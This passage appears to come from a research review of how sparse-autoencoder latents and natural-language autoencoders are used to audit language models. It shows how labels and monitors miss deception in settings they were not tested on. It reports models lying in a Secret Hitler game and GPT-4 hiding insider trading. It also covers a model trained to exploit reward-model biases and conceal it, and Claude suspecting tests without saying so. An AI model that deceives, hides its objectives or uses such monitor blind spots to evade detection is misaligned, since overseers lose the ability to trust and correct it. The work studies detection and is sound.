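Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, each in four versions (English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic). Each version had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of an SAE's 16,384 latents fired on the last token of each.

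The first question was whether the latents respond to meaning at all. For two texts, Karne calculated

overlap = latents active on both / latents active on at least one

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have only their meaning in common. The overlap between their active latents averaged 0.39 across layers and peaked at 0.57, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 22 latents fire on each text, which is typical of one middle layer, the texts share about 12 latents at an overlap of 0.39 and about 5 at 0.13. When only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, the overlap was 0.73. Many latents therefore respond to something like meaning.

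Karne then tested individual labels. For each sentence, Karne selected the latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, then discarded those whose Neuronpedia labels described a language, a script or a form of words. The remaining labels described content, so their latents should also have fired on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they didn't.

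| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 53, the latents failed to fire on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on the English paraphrase (30.1% against 7.3%). In layer 16, the ratio was only 1.4. One latent labeled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The results were similar with labels from a second language model and in smaller versions of Gemma.

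Karne warns that the cross-language figures are upper bounds. Karne chose latents that fired on one English and one Russian text, and the English paraphrase and Russian original in the test are rewordings of those texts. This favours English and Russian, which exaggerates the gap to Serbian. The comparison between Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin script avoids this problem because Karne used neither version to choose latents. In layer 53, latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but in layer 16 there was no clear difference.

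Some of the misses are evidence of a bad label. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples. But only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. In the rest, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label didn't mention. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It didn't fire on the Cyrillic version, but that doesn't show that it overlooks emergency preparedness in Cyrillic.

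Using only the last token may also have inflated the miss rates. If a latent fired on the Serbian word for mice in the middle of a sentence but not on the last token, Karne's method would still count a miss.

Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms a model saw most often in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian websites use Latin script more than Cyrillic. The rarer the form, the higher the miss rate, though three languages are too few to rule out other explanations.

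### How far the Serbian result applies to parts

The Serbian study is about language and script, but its results illustrate a more general problem, which is that a label can fit a latent's strongest examples without indicating where the latent fails. If the latent misses cases because they were rare in training, latents for eyes may also miss eyes shown without faces.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to tests of parts and wholes. Translation changes the part itself, so a latent may fail to activate on "miševi" because the network represents the word poorly. In a test of parts, the eye stays the same and only its surroundings change. Every Serbian sentence is also complete, so the study never removes the whole, whereas the two-by-two design does.

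A latent for mice should respond the same way to both scripts, so a difference between them is a fault in the network, but it isn't necessarily a fault that the eye latent doesn't activate on a lone circle in the SVG drawings.

### When a single word is enough

A labeller can also make the opposite mistake and describe a whole context when one word from it is enough to activate the latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this mistake in latents for reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. But these solutions are full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent for "wait" would do well in the comparison.

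Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such latents. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread evenly over many other directions. If each direction has its own dictionary entry, a sparsity penalty with weight λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1, g covers 100 directions and λ is 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, so around 95% of them disappear. The code keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning. A real SAE could instead learn directions for common kinds of reasoning, so this is only a motivation for the experiment.

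The experiment covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data:

1. Rank an SAE's latents by how much more strongly they fire on reasoning than on ordinary web text, and keep the top 100.
2. For each latent, find the words and short phrases in the reasoning texts that activate it most.
3. Insert a few of these into ordinary text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase.
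4. Measure how far the latent's average activation rises, in standard deviations.

The table gives the lowest and highest counts per 100 latents across the 14 combinations that make up the main results. It classifies each latent by the most effective way of inserting the words.

| Class | Rise in activation | Latents per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5–0.8 | 6–16 |
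| Weakly token-driven | 0.2–0.5 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 |

Ma and colleagues add up the first three classes and conclude that a few words activate 45–90% of the supposed reasoning latents. That total is generous, because it counts rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The first class is better evidence, and it alone contains between a quarter and two thirds of the latents.

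For each context-dependent latent, a language model guessed what the latent detects and tried to prove the "reasoning" label wrong. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent would not activate. None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so even latents with good labels might fail. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents, because a network could spread reasoning over many of them.

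The "eye" and "reasoning" labels go wrong for the same reason. The strongest examples contain both the part and the whole, so they fit a label for either one. The "eye" label leaves out a context that the latent needs in order to activate, which leads an auditor to rely too much on the latent being inactive. The "reasoning" label adds a context that the "wait" latent doesn't need, and this leads to false alarms.

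### Explainers that test their own labels

Newer systems don't rely only on existing examples. They create new inputs, measure the latent's response and revise the label.

In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four labels for a latent based on the ten examples that activate it most strongly. It then writes a test text for each label, checks how strongly the latent fires on that text, and accepts, rejects or rewrites the label. Neuronpedia's label for one latent in Qwen3-4B described negative contractions with "n't". In SAGE's tests the latent did not respond to "won't" or "don't", and the new label covers only "can't".

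SAGE can also find that a latent responds to a word only in some contexts. Neuronpedia associated a latent in Gemma 2 2B with locks in multithreaded code. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", which didn't activate the latent, and added to the label that the latent doesn't respond to ordinary uses of "lock".

In all 12 combinations of model and layer, SAGE's labels were better for generating text that activates the latent, though each combination included only ten latents. The score for this rose from 0.12 to 0.67 in the deepest GPT-OSS-20B layer tested. Predictions of activations on held-out text improved much less.

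Liu and colleagues' system, DAFI, can label a latent without starting from any examples. It places each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary after the start-of-text marker and records which ones activate the latent. For one latent, Neuronpedia's 45 examples were mostly of the word "the". The scan found tokens such as "Nel" and "Nella", and DAFI labelled the latent as Italian words that combine a preposition with an article. The latent fired on all the new prompts that fitted this label and on none of the similar prompts that didn't.

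Another latent responded to none of the 255,994 tokens. DAFI then put "Despite" in front of each token, and 39 of them activated the latent, most strongly "soundness". These results fill all four cells of the part-whole design, with "soundness" as the part and "Despite" as the context:

| | After "Despite" | Without "Despite" |
|---|---|---|
| "soundness" | 9.75 | 0 |
| Nearly all other tokens | 0 | 0 |

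The interaction is 9.75 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 9.75, so this latent behaves like the conditional eye detector. The activations are measured after the SAE's threshold is applied, so they don't show whether the interaction comes from the network or the threshold.

DAFI seldom searched for such conditions. When Liu and colleagues used it to label 100 latents, only five led to scans beyond the first. It also uses prompts of a few tokens, so it could easily miss a condition that takes a paragraph to set up.

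*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to train the labeller itself. The labeller receives a latent's decoder vector and proposes several labels. Another model writes texts to match each label, and training favours the labels whose texts activate the latent most. Neuronpedia had labelled one latent in Gemma 2 9B as web development and programming instructions, but a text about HTML written from that label did not activate it. SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, above the previous maximum of 80.6.

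During training, He and colleagues score each label by the highest activation that any of its texts produces, so a label that names one strong trigger gets the full score even if the latent also fires on many other things. SAEExplainer may therefore replace labels that are too broad with labels that are too narrow.

The main weakness in testing labels for parts is the choice of test texts. A language model asked to write about eyes will usually put them in faces. The conditional eye latent then fires on every text, and the label "eye" passes the test. SAGE found the limits of the "lock" latent because "lock" has two common meanings, so GPT-5 had an obvious second context to try. An eye without a face is a less obvious test, so the instructions would probably have to specify it.

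### What it takes for a label to pass

Some labels do pass independent checks. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) labelled latents from Llama 3.1 8B to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. Shen gave one language model 12 passages from the criteria that decide who can join a trial, six on which a latent fired and six on which it didn't, and the model proposed two names for the latent. A second model received only the names and 12 new passages, and had to pick out the ones on which the latent fired.

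Shen scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of passages the second model correctly called active and inactive, and FP and FN are the numbers of false detections and misses. A perfect answer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. A name passed if it scored at least 0.7, which allows one error, or two if both are false detections or both are misses. Flipping a coin for each passage would produce a passing score about 1% of the time. Of 11,082 names, 1,772 (16%) passed.

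To see whether this success depended on the SAE, Shen repeated the procedure with the model's neurons and with random directions. The comparison covered only features that helped predict whether a trial would be completed. In the standard test, the active passages were those where the feature fired most strongly. The harder test also included passages where it fired weakly. The table shows the percentage of names that passed.

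| | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 46 | 25 |
| Neurons | 25 | 7 |
| Random directions | 20 | 4 |

SAE latents did about twice as well as random directions in the standard test and about six times as well in the harder one. Easy tests may therefore partly explain why random baselines did so well in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Shen also compared the latents with experts' annotations of 167 clinical attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy. Single SAE latents detected 58 reasonably well (an F1 score above 0.5), compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons.

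These results are good evidence that many labels describe something real. Passing the harder test means that a label is enough to recognise where a latent fires, even weakly, but three quarters of the SAE latents failed it. Every passage also came from the same type of document, so the test doesn't show whether the labels hold in other kinds of text.

The label "eye" would also pass Shen's test for the conditional eye latent. With six pictures of eyes in faces and six random pictures, the MCC would almost certainly be 1. The label fails if the 12 pictures instead include three each of eyes in faces, loose eyes, faces without eyes, and neither. The latent fires only on the eyes in faces, but a judge who sees the label "eye" expects it to fire on the three loose eyes too. This gives three correct detections, three false ones, six correct rejections and no misses, so the MCC is 18 / √972 ≈ 0.58,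 compared with 1 for the label "eye in a face".

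## What context dependence does to audits

An "eye" latent that needs a face doesn't spoil every audit that uses it. The damage depends on what the auditor infers from the latent:

| Use of the latent | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | The "deception" latent stayed at zero, so the model didn't deceive anyone | Sensitivity in the audited setting |
| Monitoring | Raise an alarm whenever the latent exceeds a fixed threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at that threshold in every setting |
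| Suppression | Subtract the latent's direction so that the model stops lying | A constant effect |
| Search and test | Find latents that may cause a bad answer, then intervene on each | An effect in the setting where the auditor tests it |

For monitoring, a latent has to fire in the right places, and its activations have to stay comparable in size across contexts. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless and harmful transcripts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In ordinary chats, harmless transcripts average 2 and harmful ones average 6. A threshold of 4.33 raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless transcripts and catches 95% of the harmful ones. If harmful transcripts average only 4 in long coding sessions, the same threshold catches 37% of them. If harmless transcripts average 3 in those sessions, false alarms rise to 9%. The feature's direction could stay the same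 throughout, because the theorem by Saurez and colleagues fixes the direction but not the size.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. A developer can count false alarms in a new setting using ordinary transcripts, since nearly all of those are harmless. To count misses, the developer needs examples of the harmful behaviour in that setting, and often has very few.

### What a silent latent is worth

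Let p be the probability of the behaviour before the audit, s the share of cases that the latent catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains when the latent is silent:

P(behaviour | silent) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 10% and f = 1%, the results are:

| Cases the latent catches | Probability if it is silent | Probability if it fires |
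|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 35.7% |

If a latent that catches 20% of cases does not fire, the probability falls only from 10% to 8.2%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. If it does fire, the probability rises to 69%, which is a good reason to investigate. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has a similar view. He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

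An auditor has to estimate s in the setting under audit. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of lies in passages that openly discuss dishonesty and 5% of lies elsewhere. If 94% of the lies in a test set come from such passages, the latent fires on 90% overall, and the auditor may expect the probability of a lie to fall to 1.1% when the latent doesn't fire. In transcripts where nobody mentions dishonesty, it falls only to 9.6%. Even a small change of setting can matter, as when Karne changed only the script of a Serbian sentence.

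Checking more latents doesn't necessarily help. If five latents each detect 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the probability falls to 3.7% when none of them activates. If they all depend on the same context, none will activate when it is missing, and the probability stays at 8.2%. Latents with similar labels probably do miss some of the same cases, because the labeller wrote those labels from similar passages.

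### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example of silent deception latents in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The model receives a made-up transcript of five rounds and enters in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. Two other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders.

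All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, though some had only two trials. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten trials. The prompt told the models to play the game ruthlessly to win, so the results are better evidence about lying on request than about lying spontaneously.

To examine the lies from inside, the researchers used Gemma 2 and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the latents they found had these labels:

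- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

All four latents were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The four were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid its insider trading from its managers.

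The paper doesn't report activation values or the share of lies on which each latent fired, so we can't estimate s in the formula. An appendix also describes two of the four latents as "consistently flagged", apparently by the label search and not during the lies. Still, an auditor who had searched for "deception" and trusted the result when the latents didn't fire would have cleared a model that was plainly lying.

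### Deception as a topic

These four latents may track deception as a topic rather than the act of lying. A label such as "deception and betrayal" can come from passages that discuss betrayal but contain no lies. Liars seldom discuss deception. Gemma's speech in the game was about open governance and transparency, so we would not expect latents that track the topic of deception to fire on it.

On this explanation, the latents' failure to fire isn't an example of context dependence. A context-dependent deception latent would fire on lies in some settings but not others, whereas a topic latent labeled "deception" is mislabeled in every setting. To establish context dependence, DeLeeuw and colleagues would have needed at least one setting in which the same latents fired because a model was lying, and they don't report one.

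The topic explanation is more likely, but a topic latent should fire on the full rules of the game, which mention deception several times. The researchers used a shortened version with Gemma and don't say which tokens they measured. If the latents didn't fire even on the word "deception" in the rules, the topic explanation would be doubtful too. Other possible explanations are absorption by a more specific latent and a distinction inside the network between lying and playing a role.

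It would be possible to separate the topic from the act by changing the model's secret role:

| | Says "I am a Liberal" | Says "I am a Fascist" |
|---|---|---|
| Model is a Fascist | Lie | Truth |
| Model is a Liberal | Truth | Lie |

A latent for lying should fire in the top left and bottom right cells. A latent for secrecy as a topic should fire in all four, because every version of the game has hidden roles. The secrecy latent that fired in the original experiment may well be a topic latent, and if so it would also fire for honest players. Liberals have no reason to call themselves Fascists, so the experimenter would have to ask for that lie explicitly.

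DeLeeuw and colleagues got better results from latents they hadn't chosen by label. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared average activations between prompts where it made the trade and prompts where it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters in a two-dimensional plot. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". The prompts were worded differently, so the clusters may reflect the wording rather than the decision. A smaller Llama model, which apparently hadn't made the decisions, produced similar clusters, which also suggests that they reflect the wording.

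### Steering away from a lie

The same team tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a version of the game with snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 latents, many with labels about deception, from the lowest setting to the highest. The model almost always kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. This fits the topic explanation, since suppressing deception as a topic should stop the model from talking about deception but not from deceiving.

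There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Turning up a latent labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology. An auditor looking for a way to control lying would not have picked that latent from its label.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested steering more generally by repeating the main experiments of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results, but steering depended on the layer, the strength and the context. Latents on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. These results show that a demonstration in one model is a poor guide to what steering will do in another. They don't show that the original demonstrations were fragile, because those used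 Claude 3 Sonnet and different SAEs.

Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers use steering both to control the model and to check labels that nobody has time to verify by hand. If the effect of steering varies with context, a successful demonstration is weak support for either use.

### The shape of a latent's effects

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the variation itself is the object of study. The researchers took SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and removed one active latent at a time in many different contexts c. For each removal, they recorded the change in the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to every possible next token:

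Δ(c) = logits without the latent − logits with the latent

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so errors in that reconstruction don't count as effects of the latent. If a latent had a constant effect, all the changes it causes would lie along one direction. Hoang and colleagues found that this was rare in all three types of SAE they tested.

The paper distinguishes value-like latents from pointer-like latents. A value-like latent carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country that Paris is in. A pointer-like latent helps operate on whatever the context contains, such as by copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of value-like latents were more orderly but usually covered several directions, while those of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered.

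A latent can do the same job across prompts even when its effects are scattered. Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" by 2 in one prompt and the score of "chair" by 2 in another. The latent did the same job both times, but the two changes have a cosine similarity of zero because they affect different words. An auditor who expects a latent to have "the same effect" across prompts has to decide whether that means affecting the same words or doing the same job.

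For deception, a latent's consistency probably has to mean that it does the same job in each context. A false answer is "Liberal" in one conversation and "no, the tests passed" in another, so a latent that caused lying would promote different words each time. Testing it on word scores alone would make it look unreliable. This is an extrapolation, because Hoang and colleagues studied copying, rule-following, translation and facts about cities. Their evidence on pointer-like latents is also limited, with only 4 to 78 latents for each of the three purely pointer-like tasks.

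### A latent that predicted failure without causing it

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), argues that findings about a model's internals can serve as evaluations only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its main example is a model that translates "doctor" into Spanish as masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that fires on all of them could represent either property. Its firing could therefore mean that the model is biased or that it has only detected the person's gender. The paper also cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chats but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

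In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, an audit of GPT-2 small, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied such standards to their own result. They gave the model 300 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model got 79.7% right. They then looked for latents that fired more on the failures.

One latent stood out, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its label was about cryptographic keys, but it fired on sentences in which John gave Mary "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. The obvious explanation is that GPT-2 confuses house keys with encryption keys and mixes up the two people.

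Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks:

- **Removing the latent.** Accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one more failure. If the latent had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen.
- **Predicting failure without the SAE.** A classifier using the raw activations did as well as one using the 100 best latents, with scores of 0.929 and 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
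- **Generating new sentences.** Over five random seeds, the model always failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences, but this latent was the best predictor of failure only once.

The explanation based on this latent therefore doesn't hold, although the behavioural finding does. However, the removal test is limited because nine other latents predicted failure almost as well, and several may carry the same information. If so, removing one would change little even if the latents together caused the failures.

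A drop in the unwanted output is not enough either, because almost any large disturbance can produce one. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each model, layer and type of data, they picked the latent whose suppression most reduced the probability of the private text. They then pushed the activations the same distance in random directions.

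Suppression worked in 17 of 36 cases by the usual standard of lower probability. Only one case passed when the private text also had to fall in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and both effects had to be at least five times those of a random direction. Lowering that threshold to twice the random effect raised the number of successes only to three. In one layer of Gemma, random directions had a larger effect than the chosen latent for all four types of data.

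In the one success, the latent suppressed patients' names in Llama under all nine prompt formats, including Korean and the data format JSON, which differed from the format in training. None of 20 other directions from the same SAE suppressed the names nearly as well, and the model's scores on three knowledge tests changed by at most one point. So a latent's effect can hold across quite different contexts, and a test with random controls can identify such latents.

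### When a conditional latent is better

Context dependence isn't always a defect. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a lie to the user and 1,000 contain false statements in fiction or quotations. Consider two invented latents:

| Latent | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on false statements anywhere | 90 of 100 | 900 | 9% |
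| Fires on them only in answers to the user | 60 of 100 | 20 | 75% |

The conditional latent is better for an auditor who has time to read 80 transcripts, because it leads them to 60 lies, while the unconditional latent would lead them to about seven. But the conditional latent is worse for ruling out lies, since it misses 40 of them and the unconditional latent misses 10.

Some audits avoid the problem by not relying on labels to find their latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe such a method from OpenAI. It begins with prompts to which a model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For each bad response, it estimates how much every latent contributed:

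δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation vector at token t of the prompt, ā is the average activation vector over many prompts, and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient gₜ measures how the response's loss changes with the activations, where a lower loss means a more likely response. Suppose gₜ · dᵢ is −0.5, and the activation vector lies 3 units further along dᵢ than average. Then δ is 1.5, so setting the activation along dᵢ back to its average would raise the loss by about 1.5. The auditor averages δ over tokens, subtracts the average for a good response to the same prompt, and keeps the 100 latents with the largest differences.

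The estimate takes little enough compute to use on a dictionary of two million latents, but it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the average and the actual activation. So Dupre la Tour and Mossing treat the 100 latents as candidates. They steer with each one, generate new responses, and have GPT-5 grade those responses.

This procedure doesn't depend on any of the three claims about context invariance. It uses only the activation vector's position along the latent's direction, not the latent's own activation. A latent can therefore still get a high score when the SAE's threshold has set it to zero or when it has lost cases to absorption.

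The researchers applied the method to two models. One had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For both, the top 100 latents included more that could steer the behaviour than a list based on differences in activation between a misaligned and an aligned model.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it in separate, well-behaved models increased misaligned responses by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. GPT-5 summarised the passages that activated it most as long political arguments and emotional public commentary, so someone searching labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would have missed it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature for its effect on the model's writing.

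The method has to start from examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain a known problem but can't show that a model has no problem. Success in these two cases also doesn't guarantee that the latent would have the same effect in a third.

Steering can also be useful if someone tests it on the task that matters. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why the team at Google DeepMind now judges its work by measurable tasks on current models. One influence was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise safety tests, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

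### Descriptions written for one activation

Another way to avoid fixed labels is to write a new description for every activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two trained copies of a language model. One describes an activation vector in a few short paragraphs, and the other is trained to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions, and the finished systems explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

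A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no dictionary entries that must mean the same thing in every context. Anthropic used NLAs in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the most convincing cases are those where another method confirmed the description. For example, an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything obviously Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The conclusion rests on those files, which anyone at Anthropic could check, so it depends little on whether every description was accurate.

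In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. A separate analysis based on SAE features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The SAE features only had to be interpretable in that one transcript.

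NLA outputs also often contain false details about the text, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text against the text itself. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and auditors care about those most.

Researchers faced this problem when they used NLAs to measure whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if any token's description mentioned an evaluation in the sense of a test of the model. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as suspicious. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced a suspicion.

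Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, which is good evidence that it measures something real. Steering the model towards or away from "this is a test" also changed the measure as expected, but this is weaker evidence, because adding a direction to the activations is bound to affect a description of them.

The NLA's errors were similar to those of labelled latents. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were about designing evaluations, so the flags reflected the topic rather than suspicion. In a well-known test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling. If a suspicion occupies 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 22% chance of including any of them. But even the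 descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. The absence of suspicion in the NLA's descriptions is therefore also weak evidence that the model had none.

### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can test whether such tools help with a complete investigation by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking an auditor to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 biases of the reward models used to train chatbots. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it adds chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly like that.

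The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, but not if it found only a few odd habits. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias as a concept.

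The SAE's training data explains much of this failure. In an earlier audit of the same kind, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, no context can activate one. An auditor who searched this SAE for "reward model" and found nothing would therefore have learned something about the SAE but very little about the model.

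The NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through the network described individual biases but not the idea behind them, which appeared only in an NLA for a layer just before the middle. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, plain text search worked so well that the NLA added nothing.

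These results are better than those in AuditBench, where SAEs gave an automated investigator only limited help. But in every success, the agent or researchers got a possible explanation from the tool and then looked for evidence in the model's behaviour, its training data or another analysis.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explains that the company increasingly needs to inspect activations because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

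### Which conclusions fail and which stand

The verdict on an audit depends mainly on whether its conclusion goes beyond the settings in which someone tested it:

| Conclusion | Verdict | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent stayed at zero, so the behaviour is absent | Fails | A high catch rate on known cases in the same setting |
| The monitor worked in chats, so it will work in coding sessions | Fails | New measurements of false alarms and misses in coding sessions |
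| Subtracting this direction stops the behaviour in general | Fails | Tests in varied contexts, with random directions as controls |
| The highlighted part of the image decided the result | Fails if part vectors leak | An isolation audit or a swap of parts |
| The latent fired, and the transcript confirms the behaviour | Stands | Nothing further |
| Changing this latent changed this response more than random directions did | Stands for this response | Nothing further |
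| The tool suggested a cause, and the training data contained it | Stands if removing the data removes the behaviour | Retraining without the data |

An audit's conclusion can be true even if the inference behind it fails. A model whose deception latent is inactive may be honest, but the inactivity is poor evidence of its honesty.

Auditors can learn more from a latent's silence if they first test the latent on known cases. Suppose they produce 30 lies in the setting they want to audit, and the latent fires on all 30. They can then be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such lies. With the earlier figures and a 90% detection rate, silence lowers the probability of a lie from 10% to about 1%. If the latent fires on only six of the 30, they know not to rely on it.

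The planted lies have to resemble the ones the auditors are worried about. This is feasible for a lie about a test result in a coding session, but much harder for a hidden objective that nobody has thought of, because the auditors don't know what to plant or which context would reveal it.
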